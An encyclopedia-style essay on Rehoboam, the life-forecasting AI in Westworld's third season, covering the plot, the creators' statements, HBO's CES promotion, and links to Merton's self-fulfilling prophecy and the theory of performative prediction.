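# Rehoboam and the predictive control of human lives in Westworld's third season

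## The series and its turn in the third season

Rehoboam is a fictional artificial intelligence in *Westworld*, a science fiction series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created and ran for the American network HBO. It forecasts the life of every person on Earth and steers each of them to keep society stable. The series ran for four seasons, from 2016 to 2022, and moved far from its original premise, which came from Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. The first two seasons take place mostly inside theme parks where people control robots. In the third season, subtitled *The New World*, a robot leaves the park and discovers that Rehoboam is controlling people. HBO broadcast the season's eight episodes between 15 March and 3 May 2020.

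### Hosts, loops and the guests' data

The park belongs to Delos, a company that sells rich guests a stay in the Wild West. Its inhabitants are hosts, humanlike robots that guests may befriend, rape or shoot without consequence, since the hosts' programming forbids them to hurt a guest and technicians wipe their memories once a storyline has run. Each host lives in a loop, a scripted daily routine. Short (2016), in *These Violent Delights*, noted that hosts can improvise slightly when a guest interferes but eventually return to the core loop. Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter and the oldest host in the park, repeats the line "There is a path for everyone" in the first episode. Inverse connected it with the hosts' predetermined storylines, which reach the same outcome even if details vary. Over the first season, a software update by the park's director, Robert Ford, lets Dolores and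 some other hosts recover their erased memories, and they become conscious. Maeve Millay, who runs the town's brothel, is one of them. Bernard Lowe, the park's head of programming, discovers that he is a host. The season ends with Dolores shooting Ford dead in front of guests and investors.

The second season follows the hosts' revolt and reveals that Delos had secretly recorded its visitors for years and stored the results in a data bank, the Forge. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 2 Ending Explained* lists DNA samples, bodily fluids and readings of the guests' thinking, which Delos took through sensors in every hat. Delos wanted to make people immortal by copying their minds and running them in host bodies, but the copies kept failing. In the finale, the Forge's own AI tells Dolores and Bernard that the copies failed because they were too complicated. In The Daily Dot's account of the scene,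 10,247 lines of code are enough to recreate James Delos, the company's founder, and he abandons his son Logan at the same moment every time the system replays his life. "The truth is that a human is just a brief algorithm," the AI tells them. Dolores reads some of the guests' files and escapes to the mainland with the control units of several hosts, including Bernard's. Nothing in the series proves the AI's claim, but the third season depends on it, because if a person is a short program, anyone with enough data about that person can predict the rest of their life.

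### The story of the third season

Three months later, Dolores is in Los Angeles. The exact year is uncertain. TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Creators Give Us Insight Into Incite and Dolores’ Plans* puts the action in 2058, while Dolby's *The Sound of Westworld* (2020), an interview with the sound team, gives "circa 2057". Using a false identity, Dolores has become close to Liam Dempsey Jr., whose late father co-founded Incite, the technology company that owns Rehoboam and serves as its public face. Entertainment Tonight's *'Westworld': Aaron Paul on Meeting Evan Rachel Wood's Dolores in Season 3* describes Incite's business as massive data collection and analysis that secretly seems to take away people's free will. Liam turns out to be a figurehead, because his father never gave him the codes to the machine. Dolores forces Liam's head of security, Martin Connells, to name the man who does have access,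 then replaces Connells with a host copy. She leaves with a gunshot wound, and a stranger stops to help her.

The stranger is Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction and commits petty crimes through Rico, an app for illegal jobs. He needs the money partly for his mother's medical bills. Dolores later shows him his profile, the file that holds Rehoboam's data on him and its forecast of his future. It predicts that he will kill himself within about ten years, and Rehoboam has been keeping better opportunities from him because of that forecast. He then joins Dolores.

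The man with access is Engerraund Serac, secretly the richest person in the world. He built Rehoboam with Liam's father, and he says their aim was to stop humanity from destroying itself. Rehoboam cannot reliably predict or control some people, called outliers, so it classifies them as dangerous. Serac locked them up, including his brother Jean-Mi. He also tries to buy Delos to get its guests' data. He recruits Maeve against Dolores by promising to reunite Maeve with her daughter. Dolores has an ally inside Delos, a host with the body of the dead executive Charlotte Hale and a copy of Dolores's mind.

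In the fifth episode, the false Connells uses Liam's key to get into Rehoboam and sends everyone on the planet their own profile. Riots follow. Dolores and Caleb travel to Serac's facility in Mexico, where Caleb learns that he was an outlier too. Serac's staff had put him through reconditioning, a treatment that alters detained outliers so they fit the plan again. They had then used him to hunt down other outliers while drugs suppressed his memory of it. The facility also houses Solomon, an older AI that Jean-Mi developed, and Caleb asks it for a strategy against Serac.

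In the last episode, everyone comes to Incite, where Serac connects the captured Dolores to Rehoboam and has her memories erased one by one in the search for a key to the hosts' data. Before the last memory is erased, she persuades Maeve to turn on him. Caleb gains command of Rehoboam and has it deleted. TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* treated Dolores's death as her own decision to give up her life so that others could break free, which was surprising given how much she had despised humans. Two late revelations complicate the happy ending. Dolores had chosen Caleb and arranged their meeting because, during an army exercise in a Delos park, she had seen him stand up to a soldier who wanted to rape the hosts. Bernard also comes to believe that Rehoboam had only been delaying society's collapse.

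### Humans in loops

In the park, a "loop" was a host's scripted day. By the third season, the word also means the restricted life in which Rehoboam holds a human being. Decider's *Evan Rachel Wood Teams with Aaron Paul in HBO’s ‘Westworld’ Season 3* (2020) quotes HBO's trailer, in which Dolores tells Caleb: "They put you in a cage. Decided what your life would be." She adds that her own life went the same way. In TV Insider's *‘Westworld’s Aaron Paul on Caleb’s Role in Dolores’ Season 3 Story*, Aaron Paul, who plays Caleb, says that Caleb keeps trying to break out of his routine and cannot, and that the hosts slowly realise that humans also live in endless loops. Caleb mistakes his loop for bad luck, but Dolores can recognise it because she spent decades inside a script that she could not perceive.

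The writers had set up the reversal at the end of the second season. VODzilla.co's *UK TV review* of that finale observed that the park's original premise had been reversed, because humans now had simple code that they could only follow, while hosts with the right privileges could rewrite theirs. The third season adds Serac, who exploits this simplicity. In the Forge, a human loop came from a person's character, as with a father who will always fail his son. In Los Angeles, Serac's machine maintains the loop from outside by withholding jobs.

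Rehoboam controls people less directly than Delos controlled its hosts. GameSpot's *HBO Westworld Season 3 Ending* first says that people had been secretly "scripted", then corrects this in brackets to "gently course-corrected". The correction is fair, because Delos wrote a host's lines, reset its memory and could switch it off, whereas Caleb chooses his own words and friends, and even which crimes to refuse. Rehoboam instead limits the options available to him, and his life stays the same because he has little else to choose from. Only reconditioning alters the mind directly, as Delos's technicians did with hosts, and Serac's staff use it on people when limiting their options has not been enough.

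The loops can also be read as a picture of ordinary working life, with no AI involved. Paul remarked that a lot of people live like Caleb, waking up, going to work and doing their job in order to survive. Gizmodo's *Westworld‘s Creators Preview What to Expect in the Third Season* went further and compared any worker in late capitalism with a host serving its role in a simulation. Nolan leaned this way when he told Perry, in *Aaron Paul, class war and Common People* for the *Independent*, that Dolores is somewhat surprised to find an underclass in the real world, though every human civilisation has had one. Thandie Newton, who plays Maeve, told Perry that she had always seen the hosts as the dispossessed and the guests as their exploiters. This reading gives the season much of its force, since viewers can recognise Caleb's life without believing in Rehoboam. It also makes the case against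 Rehoboam less clear, because a veteran with a sick mother and a badly paid job might well be stuck in 2020. Nobody can tell Caleb's poverty from the effects of Serac's policy until the plot supplies his profile.

### What Nolan and Joy said they were doing

Nolan told Perry that he and Joy pitched this season to HBO as they walked out of the room where they had just pitched the pilot, and had been building towards it ever since. He said that a series about characters who discover they are trapped leads naturally to escape. By his account, the change of subject was not an attempt to rescue the series after some viewers disliked the second season.

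In an interview for WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018), when the second season was on the air, Nolan called the series "a flight of fancy, and a parable" and said that he did not expect AI to develop as it does in the park. He saw it arriving as voice assistants and as narrow AI, software for limited tasks, that sifts through data. He had already written about a forecasting machine in *Person of Interest*, where, as Semafor recalled, an AI known as the Machine interprets speech and predicts people's actions. Rehoboam is hardly narrow, since it has files on the whole of humanity, but unlike the hosts it is an extension of the data-sifting systems that Nolan took seriously in 2018.

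Jonathan Nolan called the new theme algorithmic determinism, the idea that systems which predict behaviour also narrow and shape it. The Playlist's *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3* reported that he described it at the 2019 San Diego Comic-Con through "the Netflix effect", in which an algorithm tracks what a viewer watches and decides what comes next. "Just picture that applied to every part of your whole life," he said. Nolan wanted a dystopia that was corrupt inside and pretty outside, unlike the dark Los Angeles of *Blade Runner*, and the production filmed it in Singapore. The sound designers worked from his related idea that noise-reduction technology has made the city seem quiet and peaceful until everything breaks down at the end.

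Nolan gave his fullest account shortly before the premiere, in Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner*. The interviewer suggested that the early seasons had been about people caught in their own behavioural loops and that this one was about technology that predicts and shapes behaviour. Nolan agreed completely, and added that there is "a feedback loop between the two". For example, when someone shows an interest in a certain kind of film or news, the system infers a preference and offers more of the same. The person chooses from those options, and the choice becomes further evidence of the preference. After enough rounds, the forecast is accurate partly because the person has seen so little else. He contrasted this with the television of his childhood, four networks and a few odd channels, which exposed people to ideas they would not have looked for.

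The contrast is less sharp than it sounds because, as Nolan said, broadcasters decided what everyone would be exposed to, so a few companies were choosing for the public long before any algorithm did. What is newer is that the choice differs from person to person, and people can't easily see what others are getting. Rehoboam's subjects likewise each live under a separate forecast, and they don't know this until Dolores's copy sends out the profiles.

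Nolan was also concerned about who owns such systems. He described a technological elite that holds a growing share of capital and whose products affect political opinion and friendship as well as work. He called the world of the season a "linear extension" of the present, about thirty years on, and quoted Dolores's line about it: "I thought your world would be so different." Winter Is Coming (2020), which discussed the interview two days before the premiere, summarized the worry as one about companies that remove randomness from life by guiding people along tailored paths. In a behind-the-scenes film, however, Nolan described a slightly more sympathetic view of human beings than before, and Joy said that the two creators wanted the season to be hopeful, as Weiss reports in *Westworld S3 aims to paint 'more sympathetic' portrait of humanity, says co-creator*. Caleb was the character meant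 to convey this hope.

### Prediction and control

In the *Entertainment Weekly* interview, Nolan also said, somewhat at odds with his other remarks, that the only reason people are not terrified of these technologies is that they recognise that "they really don't work". Nobody watches only what a platform recommends or buys only what it advertises. He expected the technologies to improve, and in the season they have. Serac's power appears to depend on forecasts that are right about nearly everyone. That accuracy is an assumption of the plot, and Nolan's only argument for it was the general trend.

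Prediction is only half of what makes Rehoboam frightening, because the machine also decides what people are allowed to do. A prediction does not have to limit a person's future, though Uproxx introduced the season as one about a machine that "predicts (and inevitably limits) your future". Rehoboam forecasts that Caleb will kill himself. A doctor who read his profile might offer him treatment, but Rehoboam keeps him out of better work, and that decision holds him in his loop.

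Control also does not require good forecasts. Delos did not need to predict what its hosts would do on an ordinary morning, because it had scripted their behavior. Nolan took comfort in the failings of present systems, but this comfort applies mainly to systems that people are free to ignore, such as those that recommend what to watch. An applicant whom an employer rejects because of a worthless score still loses the job.

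## How Rehoboam works on screen

Rehoboam first appears about half an hour into the season, when Liam takes Dolores to see it. It is a huge black metal sphere with red lights flickering inside, and it stands in the middle of Incite's headquarters in Los Angeles. The audience learns what it does mostly from three people: Liam, who can reach only its outer layers; Serac, who tells its history in the fifth episode, "Genre", and wants it to sound necessary; and Dolores, who wants to destroy it. When he shows her the sphere, Liam admits that "no one knows what the system is doing, other than its original architect," as quoted by Refinery29.

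### The data and the early versions

Liam and Serac give different accounts of the machine's origin. Liam says that his father, Liam Dempsey Sr., sketched it in a weekend and spent fifteen years building it because he thought unrealised potential was the biggest problem in the world. In "Genre", flashbacks show Serac and his brother Jean-Mi setting out to build it after a nuclear explosion destroyed Paris, while Dempsey Sr. provided the money and data. The flashbacks are better evidence than a story Liam heard from his father, although Serac narrates them. Serac calls his brother the real visionary, but TV Obsessive complained that Jean-Mi barely gets a spoken sentence.

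According to Serac, Dempsey had collected highly sensitive data on the world's population before privacy laws stopped the practice. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* reports that HBO's website for Incite explains a Privacy Act of 2039. Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ pulls back the curtain on one of its most mysterious characters* gives the amount of data as "yottabytes". A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes, or 100 terabytes for each of ten billion people.

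Rehoboam must receive news of events within minutes or hours, as well as older data, because in the third episode the false Connells reports that Incite has cut Caleb's life expectancy now that killers are after him. The source of this news is much less clear. In a film that HBO released after the first episode, Joy mentioned the trail people leave through social media, location tracking, phone calls and emails, but she was describing the present day. If the privacy laws still apply in 2058, Incite must be either exempt from them or ignoring them.

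The brothers named their versions after the first kings of Israel: Saul, David, Solomon and finally Rehoboam. In Jaworski's account, they had been through "half a dozen versions" by the time Dempsey threatened to shut the project down. He had lost patience with Solomon, which could predict the past but not the future. TV Obsessive doubted that this was prediction at all, and whether it was depends on what data the brothers had given it. If Solomon already had the records of the 2030s, reproducing that decade proved only that it could fit a pattern to known facts, and Dempsey's scorn makes sense. Serac's confidence makes sense if the brothers had withheld everything after 2030, because Solomon would then have had to work out the following years unaided, a serious test that real forecasters use.

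### From the stock market to everyone's life

The brothers won Dempsey over by stealing $5 million from him, investing it according to the machine's predictions and turning it into $100 million. This is weak evidence that a machine can forecast a person's life, though it was an excellent demonstration for an investor. A share price combines the decisions of many buyers and sellers, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. A trader can also get rich by being right only slightly more often than wrong, if he can repeat the bet. A forecast that a particular man will never marry has neither advantage. The brothers also did not steer the world's markets in this test, since $5 million is too little to move them.

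The story then skips the most important step, in which a system that picked investments became one that manages people. According to The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* (2020), Dempsey enjoyed the profits for about a decade before he became curious about how the machine worked. The change happened sometime in that decade. Serac says this was the plan from the start, with the market as bait for Dempsey, but he does not explain how employers and governments came to accept it. The Ringer's list of unanswered questions includes where the world's governments were while one company took over within a few decades.

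Liam gives one hint about the method when he says that after the last round of optimisation nobody could keep track of how many thoughts the machine has per second, then corrects himself, "Not thoughts, exactly, strategies." If he is right, Rehoboam does more than forecast events. It also has the harder task of comparing possible actions. Forecasting Caleb's life requires an estimate of what he will do as things stand, while steering him requires an estimate of what he would do in a job he is not going to get. Old records are a poor guide to this because employers never hired at random, and the people they chose may have done well for reasons unrelated to the job. A machine that decides who works where could learn more by varying its decisions and watching the results. Liam knows too little to tell Dolores whether Rehoboam does this.

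### Jobs, marriages and traffic

The season most clearly shows Rehoboam controlling people through work. In the first episode, Caleb repeats to his friend Francis what people say about a meritocracy: "The system picks the right people for the right jobs." Caleb's own failed job applications are the main example of this control. Incite also runs much of daily life in Los Angeles, including traffic.

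The other means of control appear when the false Connells sends out the profiles. Subway passengers read judgements of their own character and of the people they love, how and when they will probably die, and whether they may marry or have children. One man learns that his colleagues consider him loud and flaky. A profile evidently also includes other people's opinions of its subject, which nobody could work out from that person's own messages and purchases.

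It is unclear how a ban on marriage or children is enforced, since neither Jaworski nor The Ringer describes a scene in which anyone does so. An employer's software can reject an application without giving a reason, but stopping a couple from having a child would take a clinic, a law, or a less visible method, such as a dating service that never introduces them. The less visible method fits better, because the passengers are horrified by decisions they would already have known about if officials had been announcing them for years. Outliers whom Serac does not detain may end up in dangerous work such as war.

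Incite advertises its system as help with decisions. In the trailer, Dempsey Sr. says his company can handle problems as large as climate change and as personal as choosing a career. Input quotes his promise: "With Incite, the only choice you'll have to make is us." According to the slogan on the company's website, visitors chart their own path, which is untrue of Caleb.

### The ring and its divergences

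Between scenes, the season cuts to a black-and-white ring that represents time. The ring distorts when something departs from the forecast, and a caption gives the place and type of event. Evangelista (2020), in *What Happened This Week on 'Westworld' Season 3*, compared the ring to the circular alien writing in the film *Arrival*. In the first episode, the captions mark a "divergence" in Beihai, China, then "elevated scrutiny" in London and an "anomaly detected" in Los Angeles (Heavy, 2020). The sequence appears to follow Dolores as she closes in on Incite. Nobody explains whether the three terms form a scale.

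A trailer from January 2020 had already used the ring to tell the history of the coming decades. Cheat Sheet noted that its divergences include two real events, the Hong Kong protests and Donald Trump's impeachment. The later ones are fictional, and Motion Picture Association's *Westworld Season 3 Date Announced in Cryptic New Video* gives their dates:

| Date in the trailer | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | Assassination of the US president-elect in Buenos Aires |
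| 9 October 2025 | Thermonuclear "incident" in Paris |
| 19 February 2037 | Start of a second Russian civil war, in Moscow |
| 17 April 2039 | Start of the system, "Solomon" build 0.06 |
| 27 February 2058 | New divergence at an unknown location |

The trailer shows no disaster between 2039 and 2058, which supports Serac's claim that the machine brought peace. But the trailer also marks divergences from before the machine existed, when there was no forecast to diverge from. HBO was probably using "divergence" loosely, to mean any event that pushed the world off course. Another possibility is that Solomon added them later, while reconstructing the past, and that they mark events it failed to reproduce. These would include the destruction of Paris, the kind of catastrophe the brothers built it to prevent.

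It is also unclear whether any character sees the ring. Den of Geek interpreted the captions as Rehoboam's reports to itself. CBR observed that the ring comes before nearly every scene of the first episode and almost disappears in the second, which takes place in the park and in a simulation, outside Rehoboam's territory. The ring is therefore partly a sign to viewers that a scene takes place in the real world.

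Within the story, the ring makes most sense as a measurement of error. A thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and turns the heating up or down. Rehoboam seems to compare events with its plan in a similar way, and when they differ, it changes what some people are allowed to do or alerts Serac. This makes its success more believable, because a machine that can keep correcting people's lives does not need to predict them accurately decades in advance.

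### What the machine cannot see

Rehoboam can detect that something has gone wrong without identifying the cause. The event that alarms Serac took place at the former home of Arnold Weber, who invented the hosts with Ford and was Ford's model for Bernard. Dolores went there after her escape and used a hidden machine to build bodies for herself and Bernard. GameSpot's *Westworld Season 3* identified the house as the site Serac calls "The Divergence". According to CBR, he admits that Rehoboam had not accounted for what happened there, and its first models pointed to Maeve. Serac had Maeve's control unit stolen because of that result, although Dolores had caused the disturbance.

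Dolores is invisible to Rehoboam because she has no file. When Liam looks at her through the glasses that display people's profiles, they show nothing. She has no childhood, school record or medical history outside the park, and the data that Incite collected before the privacy laws could not have included her. Rehoboam's usual methods also don't work on her, since she doesn't need a salary or permission to marry.

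Dolores's copies create a worse problem because they replace people who do have files. Rehoboam's file on Martin Connells describes a man who is dead by the end of the first episode. His replacement has the same face and security clearance, so he can walk up to the machine and use Liam's key. Liam had said that Rehoboam would alert its owners if an outsider even touched the system. Serac's representative correctly suspects early on that someone has exploited a person who already had access, but by then Dolores is close to replacing the man responsible for security.

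Ordinary people, not only outliers, can be blind spots for Rehoboam. Serac believes that their lives contain "little white spaces", rare moments in which chance leaves a person truly free. He says this shortly before he beats Dempsey to death beside the wreck of a plane he arranged to crash. TV Obsessive thought Rehoboam could not have predicted the murder. Den of Geek's *Westworld* coverage, published before "Genre" showed the killing, suspected instead that Rehoboam had probably marked Dempsey for removal. If Serac's own account is accurate, he knew where the white space was before he used it, which put him in a better position than a forecaster who doesn't know the limits of his knowledge. But the murder also means that Serac, who owns the machine, can act outside the order he imposes on everyone else.

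The season is less careful about physical surveillance. In "Genre", Dolores keeps Liam walking because Serac can supposedly locate them only when they stand still. This is hard to accept in a city where Incite controls the traffic lights. TV Obsessive reasonably asked why Serac could not use the street cameras or the signal from Liam's glasses.

### The name and the lobby

In the Bible, Rehoboam is Solomon's son and the king under whom Israel splits in two. The people ask him to lighten the forced labour his father imposed. He refuses and threatens to discipline them with scorpions where his father used whips, and the northern tribes revolt under Jeroboam. Den of Geek thought the story suited a machine that becomes harsher as it loses control, and compared Dolores to Jeroboam, the popular rebel.

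Nolan told Insider that although he had spent nine years at Catholic school, the name had "actually nothing to do with the biblical reference". He called it a homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overcrowded future, in which a corporation called General Technics owns an AI named Shalmaneser. Selcke (2020), in *Westworld*, quoted the interview at length but did not fully believe him. Selcke accepted that Brunner had inspired the machine but thought the name must be biblical because it "lines up too perfectly". The names of the machine's successive versions support Selcke, since Brunner's novel alone does not explain the sequence Saul, David, Solomon and Rehoboam. The name Shalmaneser also appears in the Bible. In the Second Book of Kings, the Assyrian king Shalmaneser V besieges the capital of the northern kingdom that had broken away from Rehoboam.

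Nolan's account is more useful for explaining where the machine stands. Shalmaneser is in the lobby of General Technics, and Nolan loved the idea that a company would put such a machine on full display. He said that firms like Google and Facebook keep their hardware out of sight partly because it needs generators or a hydroelectric plant. Rehoboam is a quantum computer, and he imagined that such a machine could stand in the open as "just good PR", with schoolchildren walking around it. Visitors would see nothing to fear, while only a handful of people might understand what it was doing.

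The lobby therefore gives a false impression of openness. Anyone can look at the sphere, but they learn nothing about their own profile or about Serac, whose existence Incite conceals. Selcke also asked whether *Stand on Zanzibar* hinted at how the season would end. Nolan answered that things go badly for most people in the novel but turn out OK for Shalmaneser. In the show, however, Caleb has Rehoboam deleted three episodes later.

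### Psychohistory and Serac's design

Rehoboam can be compared to psychohistory, the science that the mathematician Hari Seldon develops in Isaac Asimov's older *Foundation* books to predict the future of a galactic empire. Seldon foresees a dark age of 30,000 years and plans to shorten it to about a thousand. Britt's *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation* lists three conditions for psychohistory to work. The population must be unaware of the science, the forecast must cover about three generations, and the population must number in the billions, with 75 billion as a guide.

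The last condition has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose each person's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A forecaster can do no better than chance at predicting any one choice, but if ten billion people choose independently, the share picking either option will typically be within about 0.0005 percentage points of half. Seldon can therefore predict the empire's future without being able to predict any individual's, as long as people don't all copy one another and no single person has too much influence. Asimov introduced such a person in *Foundation and Empire* (1952), where the Mule, a mutant who can alter people's emotions, wrecks Seldon's plan. Dolores has much the same role in *Westworld*.

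Britt used these conditions to argue that Serac's system is "truly moronic", though he conceded the standard was not quite fair. He objected that Serac has less than thirty years of work behind him. He also thought that trying to control every individual gives people more chances to upset the plan, and that Serac is hopeless at keeping it secret. A detained outlier explains the whole scheme to Caleb in a flashback, and the machine stands in a public building.

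The objection about time applies to long forecasts but not to job assignments. Choosing a suitable job for someone does not require data from three generations, because billions of people alive today provide examples. But Rehoboam also predicts that Caleb will die in ten to twelve years. By the trailer's dates the system has existed for nineteen years, so Serac could have checked only its earliest predictions of that length. He cannot check a forecast that humanity will become extinct.

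Britt's argument about individuals is stronger. Seldon can let people do as they like because their differences cancel out, whereas Serac treats even one unpredictable person as a threat and has to find and detain each of them. Constant correction helps him manage ordinary people, but it also makes his peace depend on the machine never stopping. Serac could have settled for influencing crime rates or elections and ignored most individual lives. The only good reason the season gives for why he did not is his theory that every outlier is dangerous.

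The criticism about secrecy overlooks the difference between knowing that the system exists and knowing what it predicts. People in the season know that Incite exists, and Caleb knows that a system picks people for jobs, yet this knowledge does not disrupt the plan. The talkative outlier does little harm either, because Serac's staff suppress Caleb's memory of him. Order breaks down within minutes once Dolores gives people their forecasts, so Asimov's first condition holds in *Westworld* in the narrower form that people must not read their own predictions.

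### Incite at the Consumer Electronics Show

HBO tested the idea on real people before the season began. In November 2019 it presented Incite as a sponsor at Wired25, a technology conference in San Francisco, where by its own account visitors took the company for a real start-up. In January 2020 it invited about 200 guests, many of them technology journalists, to dinners in Las Vegas during the Consumer Electronics Show. According to HBO's award entry, published by Love the Work (2020), staff searched the guests' online traces and compiled a dossier on each. Actors then sat among the guests, as GamesBeat (2020) also reported, and used more than 600 pages of script to steer the conversation. They brought up a wedding that someone had recently attended, a childhood trip, and a novel that someone planned to write.

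Much of the information came from the guests themselves. The registration form asked whether they were anxious about the future and invited them to enter their social media accounts. *HBO's Westworld dinner at CES 2020 teased a future without free will* (Tom's Guide, 2020) describes how a reporter gave only his Twitter name and a few brief answers, yet a hostess told him that Melvin and Walter would approve of the tuna. Those were his cats, although Melvin is really called Mervin. His menu was also personalized, and the seating plan matched people with shared interests. Later the host charted one diner's life from birth to parenthood and described how it might have gone if she had studied abroad, though the reporter suspected she was an actor.

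The dinner demonstrated only the first step of what Rehoboam does. HBO showed that a few researchers can learn intimate things about a stranger from public posts, but not that anyone can use that information to predict a life. The only forecast the writer took home was a card that put his life expectancy at 109 years, 5 months and 3 days. The guests were still uneasy, and during the meal the writer decided to delete all his social media accounts. In its entry, HBO claims that many others did so after the event, but gives no number.

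## Caleb's profile and forecasts that make themselves true

In "The Absence of Field" (29 March 2020), the season's third episode, Dolores wins Caleb over by showing him how much she knows about him, which is also how HBO's actors unsettled their guests in Las Vegas. After killing two men who were about to throw Caleb off a ledge, she takes him to breakfast at a diner he visits on the same day every year. She orders his usual meal, down to the number of cherries in his strawberry shake (The Ringer, 2020). She then shows him the transcript of a conversation he had there with a waitress when he was eight, on the day his mother abandoned him in the diner. According to CBR, the record also includes the clothes he was wearing and the food he vomited. His mother went into an institution for schizophrenia some months later.

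The file also forecasts Caleb's suicide in 10 to 12 years, which HBO's researchers could not have compiled. Its note "Marriage not recommended" is worded as advice, although Caleb has never seen it. The only work open to him is manual labour or a job that involves using a gun. "It's not about who you are, Caleb," Dolores tells him. "It's about who they'll let you become." According to CBR, his mother's illness, his post-traumatic stress from the army and the general course of his life all count against him.

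She then explains that employers refuse Caleb because nobody will invest in a man who is going to kill himself, but "by not investing, they ensure the outcome," as a viewer quoted the line on Trakt. In her account, Rehoboam forecasts Caleb's suicide, and employers turn him down because of the forecast. That leaves him with little money, dangerous work and few people close to him, all of which make suicide more likely. If he dies as predicted, the forecast was correct, and his death becomes further evidence against the next man with a similar file.

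Dolores says this while recruiting a soldier, and "ensure" is too strong. The episode shows the forecast and the refusals but not what would have happened if someone had hired Caleb. He had a terrible childhood and was grieving for a friend, so he might have been in danger whatever his job. But it is enough for her case against Rehoboam that the refusals raise the risk, and that nobody who reads his file can tell how much of the predicted danger comes from his history and how much from the treatment he gets because of the prediction.

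### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave this pattern its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which begins with a sentence by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton illustrated it with an invented bank that is solvent but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Predictions about nature do not work like this, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

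Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that it produces a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. In a bank run started by a false rumor, for example, the depositors who withdrew their money first would have looked shrewd.

In the bank example, people act on a prophecy they have heard. Merton also described a student so convinced he will fail an exam that he worries instead of studying, and fails. Caleb, by contrast, doesn't know for years that the forecast exists. Other people act on it, and he experiences only the rejections. Merton's main subject, racial discrimination in the United States, is much closer to Caleb's case. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions as strikebreakers. Those workers, shut out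 of most jobs after the First World War, then took the work that employers offered during strikes. Merton gave a similar account of schools, in which white officials who believed that Black people were inferior saw no point in "wasting" education funds on them, and later cited the small number of Black graduates as evidence. He noted that Mississippi was spending five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil.

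Merton had some evidence that exclusion was the cause. In industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, he wrote, Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared. Those unions may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is the right kind of evidence because it comes from cases where people stopped acting on the prophecy. Nobody in *Westworld* has comparable evidence about men like Caleb.

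Merton required the belief to be false at the start, as the rumour about the bank was. This part of his definition fits Rehoboam badly, because its forecast may never have been false. If its model accounts for employers rejecting Caleb, it can correctly predict where those rejections lead. The forecast would be wrong only if somebody gave him a job.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described the problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They called a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their first example, a bank considers a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The idea was already old, and social scientists had renamed it more than once. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's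 "Oedipus effect" among the later names. *Performative Prediction* added a way to analyse what happens when an institution keeps training a model on outcomes that the model has helped to cause.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on past cases, assuming that the model has no effect on the people it describes. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption. They wrote θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which forecast each person gets, and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes after an institution acts on those forecasts. For example, if a bank changes its model, it changes who pays high interest, and so who defaults. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how far off the forecast is for one case, Z.

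There are then two ways for a model to be the best. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that this one produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\; \ell(Z;\theta)$$

E stands for the average, and "arg min" for the parameters that make it smallest. The distribution here is fixed and contains the people the stable model has already judged, along with what has happened to them since. A developer who retrains the model on this data will get the same model and see no sign that anything is wrong.

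A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the outcomes that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The formulas differ only in the distribution used to take the expectation, but the second is much harder to use. A bank needs records of what happened to its customers to find a stable model, but to find an optimal one it must know what would have happened to them under other lending rules. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) therefore describes optimality as counterfactual. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that neither property implies the other in general.

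The theory also covers Nolan's feedback loop between viewers and recommendations. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model. If outcomes respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. There may also be more than one stable model, in which case a person's eventual forecast can depend on the starting model.

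### Two accurate forecasts for the same man

A simple example shows how this could happen to Caleb. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 men with his history, 10% would come to a bad end within a given period if they had decent jobs, and 30% would if they didn't. Suppose also that employers refuse to hire anyone whose forecast risk is 20% or more.

| Forecast risk | Employers' decision | Men who come to a bad end | Average squared error |
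|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hire | 100 | 0.09 |
| 30% | Refuse | 300 | 0.21 |

Both forecasts are stable. If the machine starts at 30%, employers refuse all the men, 300 of them come to a bad end, and the records match the forecast. If it starts at 10%, employers hire them all, 100 come to a bad end, and the records match again. Even a bad first guess leads to one of these two forecasts. At 19%, employers hire the men and retraining lowers the forecast to 10%. At 21%, employers refuse them and retraining raises it to 30%, so a first guess two percentage points higher leads to 200 more men coming to a bad end.

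An employer who refuses to hire the men can truthfully say that the forecast of 30% has always been right. This doesn't justify the refusal, because an employer who had hired them could say the same about a forecast of 10%. Choosing between the two policies requires comparing their outcomes, which are 100 ruined lives if the men are hired and 300 if they are refused. Checking the forecast's accuracy under either policy can't provide that comparison.

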